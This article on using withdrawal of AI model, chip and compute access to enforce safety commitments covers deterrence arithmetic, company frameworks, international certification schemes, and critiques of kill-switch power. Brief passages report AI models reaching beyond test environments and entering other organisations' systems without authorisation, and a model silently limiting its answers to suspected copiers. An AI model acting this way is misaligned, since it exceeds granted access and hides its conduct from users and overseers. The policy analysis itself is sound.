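# Revoking access to frontier AI models to enforce safety commitments

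## What can be withdrawn, by whom, and how a threat is meant to work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people who use one never have a copy of it. The company that trained the model, its developer, runs it on servers that it owns or rents. Customers reach it over the internet through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Many customers are deployers, which are companies or public bodies that build someone else's model into their products or work. If the developer closes the API, a deployer's product can stop working within hours.

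This dependence suggests a way to enforce safety commitments, meaning promises, contract terms or legal duties about how someone builds, tests, secures or uses a model. A party keeps its access only as long as it honours the commitment. In terms borrowed from research on economic sanctions, the sender is the party that threatens or carries out the withdrawal, and the target is the party whose behaviour the sender wants to change. Either can be a company or a state.

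### What a supplier can switch off

A working AI product depends on several supplies at once, and different firms control them.

| What the target loses | Who can withdraw it | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | The chance to open another account, unless the supplier checks identities |
| API access for a whole organisation | The developer or reseller | Its own software and data, which it can connect to another model |
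| One model or one capability | The developer | The developer's other models and functions |
| Cloud computing | The cloud provider | Its code and any model weights it has stored elsewhere |
| New chips | The chip maker | The chips it already has, unless the maker built in a remote lock |

A government rarely runs these services itself, but it can order the firms that do to stop supplying them. In June 2026, the American government issued such an order, which took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline.

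Developers can also withdraw some kinds of access and keep others. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, distinguish four styles of access: a chat window, an API that returns the model's answers, an API for fine-tuning (training an adjusted version of the model on the customer's own examples), and a download of the model itself. They propose that developers decide on each style separately for governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public. A developer worried that customers are training away a model's refusals could withdraw fine-tuning and leave the chat window open, which would disrupt honest customers much less than withdrawing all access.

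A company's position in the supply chain limits whom it can put pressure on. A developer can discipline its customers by cutting off their API access, but doing so puts no pressure on the developer itself. If OpenAI breaks a promise about testing, the parties that can withhold something from it are its cloud providers, its chip suppliers and the governments that can give those firms orders. Google is harder to pressure because it trains models, sells cloud computing and designs its own AI chips. These limits matter because developers made most of the commitments that people would like to enforce.

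### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are stored in files. Some developers publish these files, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded one can run it on their own or rented machines. Requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't cut off access to the downloaded copy. It can withhold the next version or sue over a breach of the licence, but the copy and any further copies will keep working. Stolen weights can also be run and copied without the developer's servers.

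Once a model's weights have been downloaded, its maker can no longer withdraw it and may also lose the safeguards built into it. Anyone with the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, according to a primer on safety commitments from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Kembery and Reed therefore ask developers to be especially cautious about any form of access that they cannot later take back.

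Open weights also weaken threats to withdraw closed models, because a customer can switch to an open model that no supplier can threaten to take away. How much they weaken the threat depends on how good the open model is.

### Stopping a use and changing a choice

Cutting off access can do two quite different jobs, and arguments about revocation often run them together.

Suppose a developer discovers that a customer is using its model to write ransomware, and closes the account. This is incapacitation, which means stopping a harmful use by removing the means. The customer can immediately no longer use that model to write ransomware, whether or not they regret anything.

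Suppose the developer's contract with a start-up that sells a tutoring app for children requires age checks, which the start-up has not built. The developer gives notice that it will cut off the start-up's API access in thirty days unless the checks are in place. This is coercion, which means changing a target's choice by threatening a loss, or by imposing a loss that ends when the target complies.

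Incapacitation produces closed accounts, which anyone with the records can count. When coercion works best, the start-up adds the age checks and keeps its API access, so there is nothing visible to count. A supplier that reports thousands of closed accounts has therefore given evidence of incapacitation but very little evidence of coercion. If the developer has to close the start-up's access, the threat has already failed once. The closure may still persuade the start-up to comply, but only if it believes that complying will restore its access, a belief called assurance. A permanent ban offers no assurance, so it puts no pressure on the banned firm to reform, although it may frighten other firms.

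Substitutes (other models, suppliers or chips the target can turn to) also affect incapacitation and threats differently. The ransomware writer only needs a model good enough for ransomware, while the start-up needs one as good as its competitors have. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier could be enough for the criminal but leave the start-up at a serious commercial disadvantage. In that case, the same cut-off would fail to incapacitate the criminal but still work as a threat against the start-up.

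### When complying pays

A simple model describes how the threat works. Let C be what the target loses by complying, V the value of access to the target, and S the value of its best substitute. If the target breaks the commitment, the sender detects the breach with probability d and, after detecting it, cuts off access with probability r. A target that complies still loses access with probability f, perhaps because the sender misreads the evidence or makes a new demand.

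A target that loses access falls from V to S, so a cut-off costs it V − S. Its expected position is then:

Complying: V − f·(V − S) − C

Breaking the commitment: V − d·r·(V − S)

Complying is the better choice when the upper expression is larger than the lower one. Cancelling V and rearranging gives

C < (d·r − f)·(V − S)

The right-hand side is the threatened loss. The first bracket is how much breaking the commitment raises the risk of a cut-off, and the second is how much a cut-off would hurt.

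In an illustrative case, C = 1, V = 10, S = 6, d = 0.5, r = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The extra risk is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the harm is 10 − 6 = 4, so the threatened loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. This exceeds the cost of 1, so the target complies.

Small changes can reverse this result. If a slightly better substitute raises S to 7, the threatened loss drops to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the target breaks its commitment. The target also breaks it if S stays at 6 but f rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because the threatened loss is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. In this second case, the sender is as strict about breaches as before but less reliable towards targets that comply. With the other values unchanged, the target's decision flips when S reaches about 6.7 or f reaches 0.15.

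The formula implies two limits. First, if f is at least as large as d·r, the threatened loss is zero or negative, and no amount of dependence on the model will make compliance worthwhile. Second, even a sender that catches every breach, always punishes and never errs can threaten a loss of at most V − S, which is 4 in the example. Age checks on a tutoring app may well cost less than access is worth, but keeping a promise to hold back a flagship model for half a year could cost its developer far more than any one supplier can take away.

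The result for f assumes that d·r is a breaker's entire chance of losing access. An erratic sender might instead cut off compliers and breakers alike, at random. With f = 0.2, a breaker would then lose access with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, against 0.2 for a complier. The gap is 0.32, the threatened loss is 1.28, and the target complies after all. Unreliability therefore ruins a threat fastest when it falls on compliers in particular, as when a sender accepts one concession and then demands another. Random unreliability weakens a threat more slowly, by giving every customer a reason to look for a better S.

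The model covers only a single decision by a target that weighs gains and losses equally. It takes r as given, although a sender that loses revenue with every cut-off may not want to carry one out. It also applies only to coercion, and so not to the ransomware writer, whose stopping does not depend on C.

### The commitments there are to enforce

Usage policies are the rules that a developer sets for customers of its service, such as bans on writing malware or designing weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to suspend or end the access of customers who break these rules, but customers have often lacked a clear account of when that will happen. Kembery and Reed called developers' decisions about access "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support", and urged developers to commit in advance to the conditions under which they would grant or revoke it. They relied on company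 documents rather than a study of actual closures. Still, their proposal fits the model well, because the target can learn from a published rule what will trigger r, and a compliant customer has grounds to expect a low f.

Frontier safety frameworks bind the developers themselves. They typically take the if-then form described in the Carnegie Endowment's primer. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. The primer's example of X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Meta, for instance, wrote that if a model reaches its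 critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development".

Developers promise to impose this kind of halt on themselves. Under the frameworks, a developer that breaks this promise does not lose cloud computing or chips as a penalty. The Carnegie Endowment's primer treats enforcement as a separate measure that regulators could choose to add later. California has added some enforcement through Senate Bill 53, which METR cites. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Those that don't face a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, but they do not lose access to anything.

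Many of these frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. The strongest commitment was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep risks below those thresholds, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies described the commitments as voluntary and set no penalty, such as loss of access, for breaking them. The commitments also let each company define what counts as its own breach, which would make d hard to determine even for a sender willing to punish.

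The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. We can roughly check whether they did by comparing the signatories in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, with METR's list of December 2025. Ten of the original sixteen appear on METR's list. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not. So most signatories did what they had said without being threatened, which counts against assuming that promises need penalties. But publishing a document takes little effort, so this is weak evidence of whether a company would shelve a finished model without a threat.

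The most recent set of promises is American. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking into other systems
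- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

The clause on hacking came after three of the signatories disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. In Anthropic's case, Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

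Loss of access is not a stated penalty here either. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism; "morally binding" was President Trump's description. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a favourable commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise treats the document as a voluntary path to self-regulation. The administration has since taken a sharper tone. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That is a threat of a sort, but it is unclear what a company would lose.

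In December the six companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Joint Commitment may raise d considerably, since an outside auditor with real access could find breaches that nobody outside the company would otherwise see, but it does not specify r. The threat depends on the product of d and r, so if r is zero, better auditing does not strengthen it, though it may still embarrass a company into keeping its commitments.

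Nvidia perhaps has the most to withhold from the other signatories, because several of them train and run their models on its chips. But its promises cover only its own conduct, and the four layers give it no role in enforcing anyone else's promises.

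## The case for making access conditional on safety

Advocates of conditional access want to add the penalty that the Joint Commitment lacks. Under their proposals, a company or country would get the best chips and models, or the right to sell its own, only while it met agreed safety standards.

Supporters of conditional access first cite the record of voluntary commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that many international AI initiatives rest on such commitments or on broad principles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) collects cases in which leading companies invested less in safety than they had promised, rushed out products or published safety frameworks that contained no real commitments. This can happen even if companies make their promises sincerely, because a developer that holds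 back a model bears the cost of the delay immediately and loses customers to rivals that don't. California's fine of up to $1 million per violation is small compared with those losses.

Losing access to chips would be a much bigger loss, and few parties control their supply. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain as of mid-2024. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML made the only machines that could print them.

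A supplier can also withdraw access quickly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic carried out the American order of June 2026 within hours. A lawsuit over a broken promise could easily last longer than the model stays in use. A supplier can also restore API access about as easily as it withdrew it, so a mistaken cut-off does less lasting damage than a penalty such as dissolving a company.

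### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the more detailed schemes. States would found an International AI Organization that certifies countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would have to write agreed minimum standards into law and show that it can enforce them. In the version the paper sketches, the standards include licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation), for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the new organisation would assess the regulators. It could also monitor companies directly for countries that lack the staff.

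A certified country could trade freely in AI. Members would refuse to import products with an uncertified country's AI anywhere in their supply chain, and they could refuse to export chips and models to that country.

The export ban hurts countries that buy AI from abroad, while the import ban hurts countries that sell it. A country with its own chip industry could withstand the export ban, but the import ban would still force it to find other customers. The import ban therefore affects the home countries of leading developers, which are hard to pressure by withholding supplies.

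Aviation already works somewhat like this. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards. If a country doesn't, the regulator can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

Sanctions cost the countries that impose them, so each member would rather leave them to others. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation, not yet created, that would make enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, and avoiding enforcement would take political effort. They admit that this condition makes the arrangement harder to launch, and that the exit of one key market could set off a cascade of others.

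### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's plan borrows loosely from the nuclear bargain, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping high-risk systems away from non-members through export controls and security rules.

To check compliance, experts from a central body would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services and diplomacy, as they already do. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do the monitoring on terms members would accept. The plan works best if private companies do most of the frontier development, because a government may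 regulate companies strictly but go easy on its own military programme.

In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which governed exports of advanced chips and the storage of model weights. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It grouped countries more by their relations with Washington than by the quality of their AI regulation. The Trump administration rescinded the rule.

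*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips, and an international agency to develop and monitor safeguards. In practice, Washington has built partnerships. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an enthusiastic account in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. This is some evidence that countries want to join American-led technology partnerships, but much weaker evidence that they would let outsiders inspect their AI regulators as a condition of joining.

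### Why add a reward

Benefit sharing is partly charity. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025), defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The usual motives include inclusive growth and technological self-determination. But benefit sharing can also give countries a reason to cooperate. O'Keefe wants it partly to compensate countries for the burden of following safety rules.

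In the simple model of a threat, adding a reward can make the target comply when the threat alone would not. When the target had the better substitute, the threatened loss was only 0.3 × (10 − 7) = 0.9, less than the cost of complying, which was 1. If the sender adds a benefit worth B = 1 that the target would lose along with access, the threatened loss rises to 0.3 × (10 + 1 − 7) = 1.2, and the target complies.

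Only 0.3 of that benefit added to the incentive to comply, because a breaker who escapes the cut-off keeps the benefit too. If the sender instead grants it only after an inspection that every complier passes and every breaker fails, the whole benefit counts, and the incentive to comply is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. No real inspection is that good, but the example shows why certification and rewards belong together. A target that must pass an inspection to receive a benefit also has a reason to let inspectors in, whereas one that faces only a penalty has a reason to keep them out.

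Rewards also affect whether countries build substitutes. A country that fears a chip ban may join the agreement, or it may start building its own chips. A country with good, cheap access to American models has less reason to spend billions on replacing them. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, similarly recommended that Washington support access to useful AI applications to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. O'Keefe adds that a club with nothing to offer may lose members to China, which offers technological aid with fewer conditions.

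The reward has to be something the sender can stop giving. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, a forerunner of the GovAI report, distinguishes sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to advanced AI, and sharing the money. They differ a lot as levers:

- Access to a model on the supplier's servers can end the day a country breaks the agreement.
- Cash already paid is gone, but the sender can withhold the next instalment.
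- Chips and model weights stay with the recipient, and they make its best substitute better.

O'Keefe worries that a state could defect and keep the shared computing power and weights. His list of possible benefits includes subsidised access to models and dedicated capacity for running them, both of which a supplier could keep under its own control. But that control may make the offer unattractive to a government that wants technological independence. No proposal here really solves this problem, because benefits that give the supplier more leverage also make the recipient more dependent.

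### Rules built into chips, and a treaty to halt superintelligence

All these schemes rely on governments to carry out the punishment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building some of the enforcement into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how the chip is used or block forbidden uses. A country would get powerful chips on condition that it followed agreed rules for using them. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, data centres and AI chips that lack the mechanism. Anyone who broke the rules could lose access to computing power.

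This could raise r considerably, since chips could stop running without a cabinet decision. It could also make the threat mutual. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a version in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding a key. Finke doesn't rely on this version, and assumes the harder case in which great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. Rival powers would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply overlapping security components, so that neither depends on the other's honesty. But they warn that one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw in a chip's licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips.

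The most drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that believes superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check how the chips were used, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips.

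Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Holdouts would face export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, then sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary the coalition would disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence. The reward is smaller than the one O'Keefe proposes, because members get only existing kinds of AI while development of more capable systems stops. The temptation to cheat may be larger, since a secret project could overtake everyone who had complied. This is probably why the draft emphasizes finding chips so heavily.

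Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a more modest case for first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development if governments decide to. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction risk should want it, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other security threats.

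### A government's power to block a model

A single country could make access conditional without waiting for a treaty. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the United States should do this. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airliners. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The penalty would fall on the developer, the party that most safety commitments are meant to bind.

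The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency could fine these developers, forbid them to release further covered models until they corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, make them restrict a model already in use. The ban on new releases is coercion with assurance, because the developer knows that correcting the violation will end the ban. Restricting a model already in use is closer to incapacitation.

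Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's options include making the agency go to court for each remedy, letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, and holding equally capable models to the same standards. In a real emergency, the agency could impose a provisional measure that would lapse if a court did not uphold it. In the model's terms, these safeguards are meant to keep f low. They would make the agency depend heavily on outside evaluators, whose findings would often determine whether it could act at all. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist and that developers may shop around for lenient ones. It suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

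Amodei runs one of the companies the rules would cover, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds partly answer that charge by exempting small competitors, but this also exempts any small developer that builds a dangerous model. Axios said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release. Within days of Amodei's essay, the government used export law to force Anthropic's own models offline. Rozenshtein called the order "standardless" and presumed it was not what Amodei had in mind.

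### Who has to hold together

Each of these plans fails if the target can get what it needs elsewhere. The assumptions each plan must make depend largely on what it would withdraw.

| Plan | Assumption about substitutes | Who must stay united |
|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Uncertified countries cannot find comparable markets or suppliers | The largest importers of AI products, and the chip exporters |
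| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | No outsider soon builds a rival chip supply chain | The United States and the allies that make chips and chipmaking tools |
| Benefit sharing (Dennis and colleagues), used as a reward | No rival offers similar help without the conditions | The countries and companies with advanced AI to share |
| Rule-enforcing chips (Aarne and Petrie) | Unregistered chips are too few to train the most powerful models | The blocs that design, make and inspect the chips |
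| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Nobody can gather enough hidden chips, or do without them through better algorithms | The United States and China |
| Power to block releases (Anthropic) | Developers cannot do without the American market | The agency and courts of one country |

The proposals disagree most sharply over China. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and steadily increase both the benefits of joining their coalition and the disadvantages of staying out. Less aligned countries could join later if they met its standards. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China jointly in charge from the start. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and they accept that their treaty would give up the American lead.

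O'Keefe's position is somewhere between theirs. He would build the coalition around America's democratic allies but leaves open whether to admit other countries. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, he writes, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless China were a member. But by then China would need the coalition's chips much less, so the coalition would have less to offer it for joining.

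## The case against: lost leverage and unchecked power

Critics make two main objections to enforcing safety by threatening to revoke access. They argue that the threat weakens with each use, and that whoever can cut off access will use that power for purposes that have little to do with safety. Both objections became much more prominent after the American order of June 2026, which many critics treat as a preview of how such a power would work.

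### Why the threat may wear out

The theory behind the first objection comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) applies their theory to Hungary's battery industry. When a few hubs carry most of a network's traffic, a state that controls a hub can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) and collect information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). Both powers last only as long as the target keeps relying on the hub.

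Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, apply this to AI models. When Washington shows that access can vanish overnight, they argue, other governments and foreign businesses learn that depending on American AI is a risk in itself. The rational response is to look elsewhere, and the easiest alternatives to find are Chinese and open source. They regard the controls on chip exports as a warning. After three years of tightening, the gap between Chinese and American AI had narrowed, perhaps because the controls forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. (The narrowing alone can't establish this, since Chinese firms had other reasons to catch up.)

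Others draw the same lesson. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, called the June order an "effective advertisement" for countries to develop their own AI. Tom's Hardware reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". In *The AI Kill Switch*, Ojha compares the episode to the McMahon Act. That American law ended nuclear cooperation with Britain after the Second World War, and Britain eventually built its own bomb.

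A cut-off may look successful at first even if it eventually weakens the sender's leverage. Restrictions hurt immediately because buyers can't quickly test and approve new suppliers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Over time, they encourage stockpiling, domestic research and parallel industries. Someone who judged the policy after three months would see the harm to the target but miss most of the sender's lost leverage.

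The strongest form of the objection is that a cut-off secures compliance at most once. In the simple model, this holds only if a single threat leads the target to improve its substitute by about 0.7, because the best substitute in the original example is worth 6 and the target stops complying once it is worth about 6.7. Suppose each threat instead leads to an improvement of 0.5. The first threat works. The second also works, because the threatened loss is still 0.3 × (10 − 6.5) = 1.05, just above the cost of complying, which is 1. By the third threat, the threatened loss has fallen to 0.9, and the target refuses.

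The value of access can also rise. If better frontier models lift V to 11 while S climbs to 7, the gap is still 4 and the threat is as strong as it was at the start. The threat therefore weakens only if substitutes improve faster than the models the sender can withhold. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* similarly argues that American leverage over allies will last only while the capability gap stays large and the terms of dependence are credible enough for allies to prefer to stay.

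A supplier also loses information when it cuts off a customer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check customers' requests for signs of misuse. Late in 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Because the group had used Anthropic's own model, the company had records to investigate. If such a group moves to a downloaded model, no supplier receives its requests, and d, the chance of detecting its next breach, falls sharply. Even when a cut-off succeeds as incapacitation and stops the current attack, the developer may therefore never see the next one.

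### The reply: most targets can't leave

Supporters can answer that learning about a dependence doesn't give anyone the means to end it. About 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI is under American or Chinese control, and the fifty highest-ranked models all come from those two countries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Nearly everyone else depends on services that a supplier can cut off. The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions on access as part of a partnership. The European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, only weeks after the June order.

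Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers those fears overblown. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it has less self-destructive options than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. But he thinks the fears are driving European policy whether or not they are justified, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models "may prove irresistible". This limits the supporters' reply, because a country that can't train a frontier model can still download one that is good enough for much of its work.

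Supporters can use the model to give a better answer. A target that complies needs its substitute only if it loses access anyway, which happens with probability f. In the example f is 0.1, so improving the substitute by one point is worth only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to a target that plans to keep complying. If f were close to zero, the target would have almost no reason to pay for a substitute as insurance. A sender that punishes only real breaches of a known rule should therefore lose leverage much more slowly than one whose customers can't predict its actions. This assumes, though, that the sender never asks for more.

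### What else the switch could be used for

The second objection is that a developer that can revoke access to enforce safety commitments will use that power to demand other things too. Developers have commercial as well as safety reasons to restrict access, and customers may struggle to tell which reason is behind a restriction. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised after Fable 5, one of its Claude models, was found to have silently limited its responses to users suspected of trying to copy the company's technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. A developer is entitled to protect its technology, but customers can't contest a restriction they don't know about, and a developer could hide a restriction on an ordinary competitor in the same way.

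A supplier may not need to close an account to put pressure on a customer. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that it can also narrow, delay or reprice access, and that once an institution has built its work around one family of models, the possibility alone changes how the two sides bargain.

Governments can do this on a much larger scale. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal scholar's article in Just Security, describes officials governing by controlling access to crucial points in the economy "to reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules". Its main example is an executive order from early June 2026 that asks developers to give the American government their most capable models 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models are covered. The order doesn't define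 a trusted partner or limit how long such partners may keep a model to themselves. This arrangement may suit leading developers, since they help write the rules and smaller rivals don't.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives hypothetical examples of what could go wrong. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It could make release depend on a model's answers about politics. The centre, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's record of retaliation makes these cases plausible. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of mid-October, the administration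 had still not published the framework that grew out of the order.

Critics on the free-market right reach much the same conclusion. R Street objected that the June cut-off came without notice or published criteria and hit a company already in a dispute with the government. It added that the same technique for getting round the model's safeguards worked on a rival's model, which the government left alone. Any later administration could use the same power against any developer that became inconvenient. A month before the order, Loesel (2026) argued in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a government that asks for safeguards against cyberweapons today might later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, where a register of algorithms begun in 2022 grew into a system in which regulators withhold approval until a model meets their ideological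 demands. China's government already had far more control over speech, so the example is stronger evidence that such a system can expand in this way than that an American one would.

Allies are exposed too. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models and chips as new instruments of American influence over friendly governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects more to the lack of published standards than to government involvement itself. It asks who sets the tiers of access, on what criteria, and what recourse there is for those denied access. By contrast, a published law gives the European Union's AI Office its powers to demand information and evaluate models. RUSI also worries about developers negotiating alone, because a company that has just fallen out with its government can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. An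 agreed standard would give the company firmer grounds to refuse.

Abuse would also weaken the threat faster. Suppose the sender keeps adding demands until complying is as bad for the target as the threatened loss. The target is then left with 10 − 0.4 × (10 − S), which is 8.4 when S is 6 and 8.8 when S is 7. The target gains 0.4 from one extra point of substitute, four times as much as when the demands were fixed, because a better substitute limits what the sender can extract. Even an ally that never expects a cut-off would have good reason to build an alternative.

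### The reply: the power exists already

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks capture is more likely without a review agency than with one. The government has already shown that it can take a model offline, and if no institution checks the evidence, one company's unvalidated claims about another's product can decide the outcome. He calls this "the very definition of capture" and wants Congress to create a review agency that uses proportionate remedies and follows the same process for every developer.

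This answers the objection fairly well for American companies, if courts hold the agency to its rules. It does less for foreign governments. Rasser suggests working towards mutual recognition with allies, but a law that Congress can amend gives an ally little protection if American foreign policy changes. A new agency also wouldn't remove the older powers. The Center for American Progress therefore wants its safeguards to apply to any restriction on a model, whichever legal authority the government uses.

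### Fixed rules for companies, other tools for states

Several critics would keep some power to withdraw models. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes formal licensing but argues that unexplained orders are worse, and calls for a statute with clear standards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, although it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Graylin and Rosenwasser want American models to stay open to the world while the US government regulates them at home.

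Together these views suggest a middle position: withdrawal suits narrow breaches by companies under fixed rules but is a poor way to influence states. A company facing a specific, published requirement knows roughly what complying will cost, and it can appeal against a mistaken cut-off. Most companies also can't build a frontier model of their own. A state, by contrast, can spend public money on substitutes for decades. No court reliably has authority over both it and the sender, and giving in to a foreign threat may lose its leaders votes, which adds to C.

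But companies and states are hard to separate in practice. Taking an American developer's models offline also cuts off its customers abroad, as happened in June, when businesses that used the models through cloud platforms lost access at the same time. A ban on a developer's next release would do less of this damage, because few customers depend on a model that isn't out yet. The middle position also gives up the main enforcement tool in the plans for certifying countries, so its supporters need some other way to make states keep their promises.

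### The facts that divide the two sides

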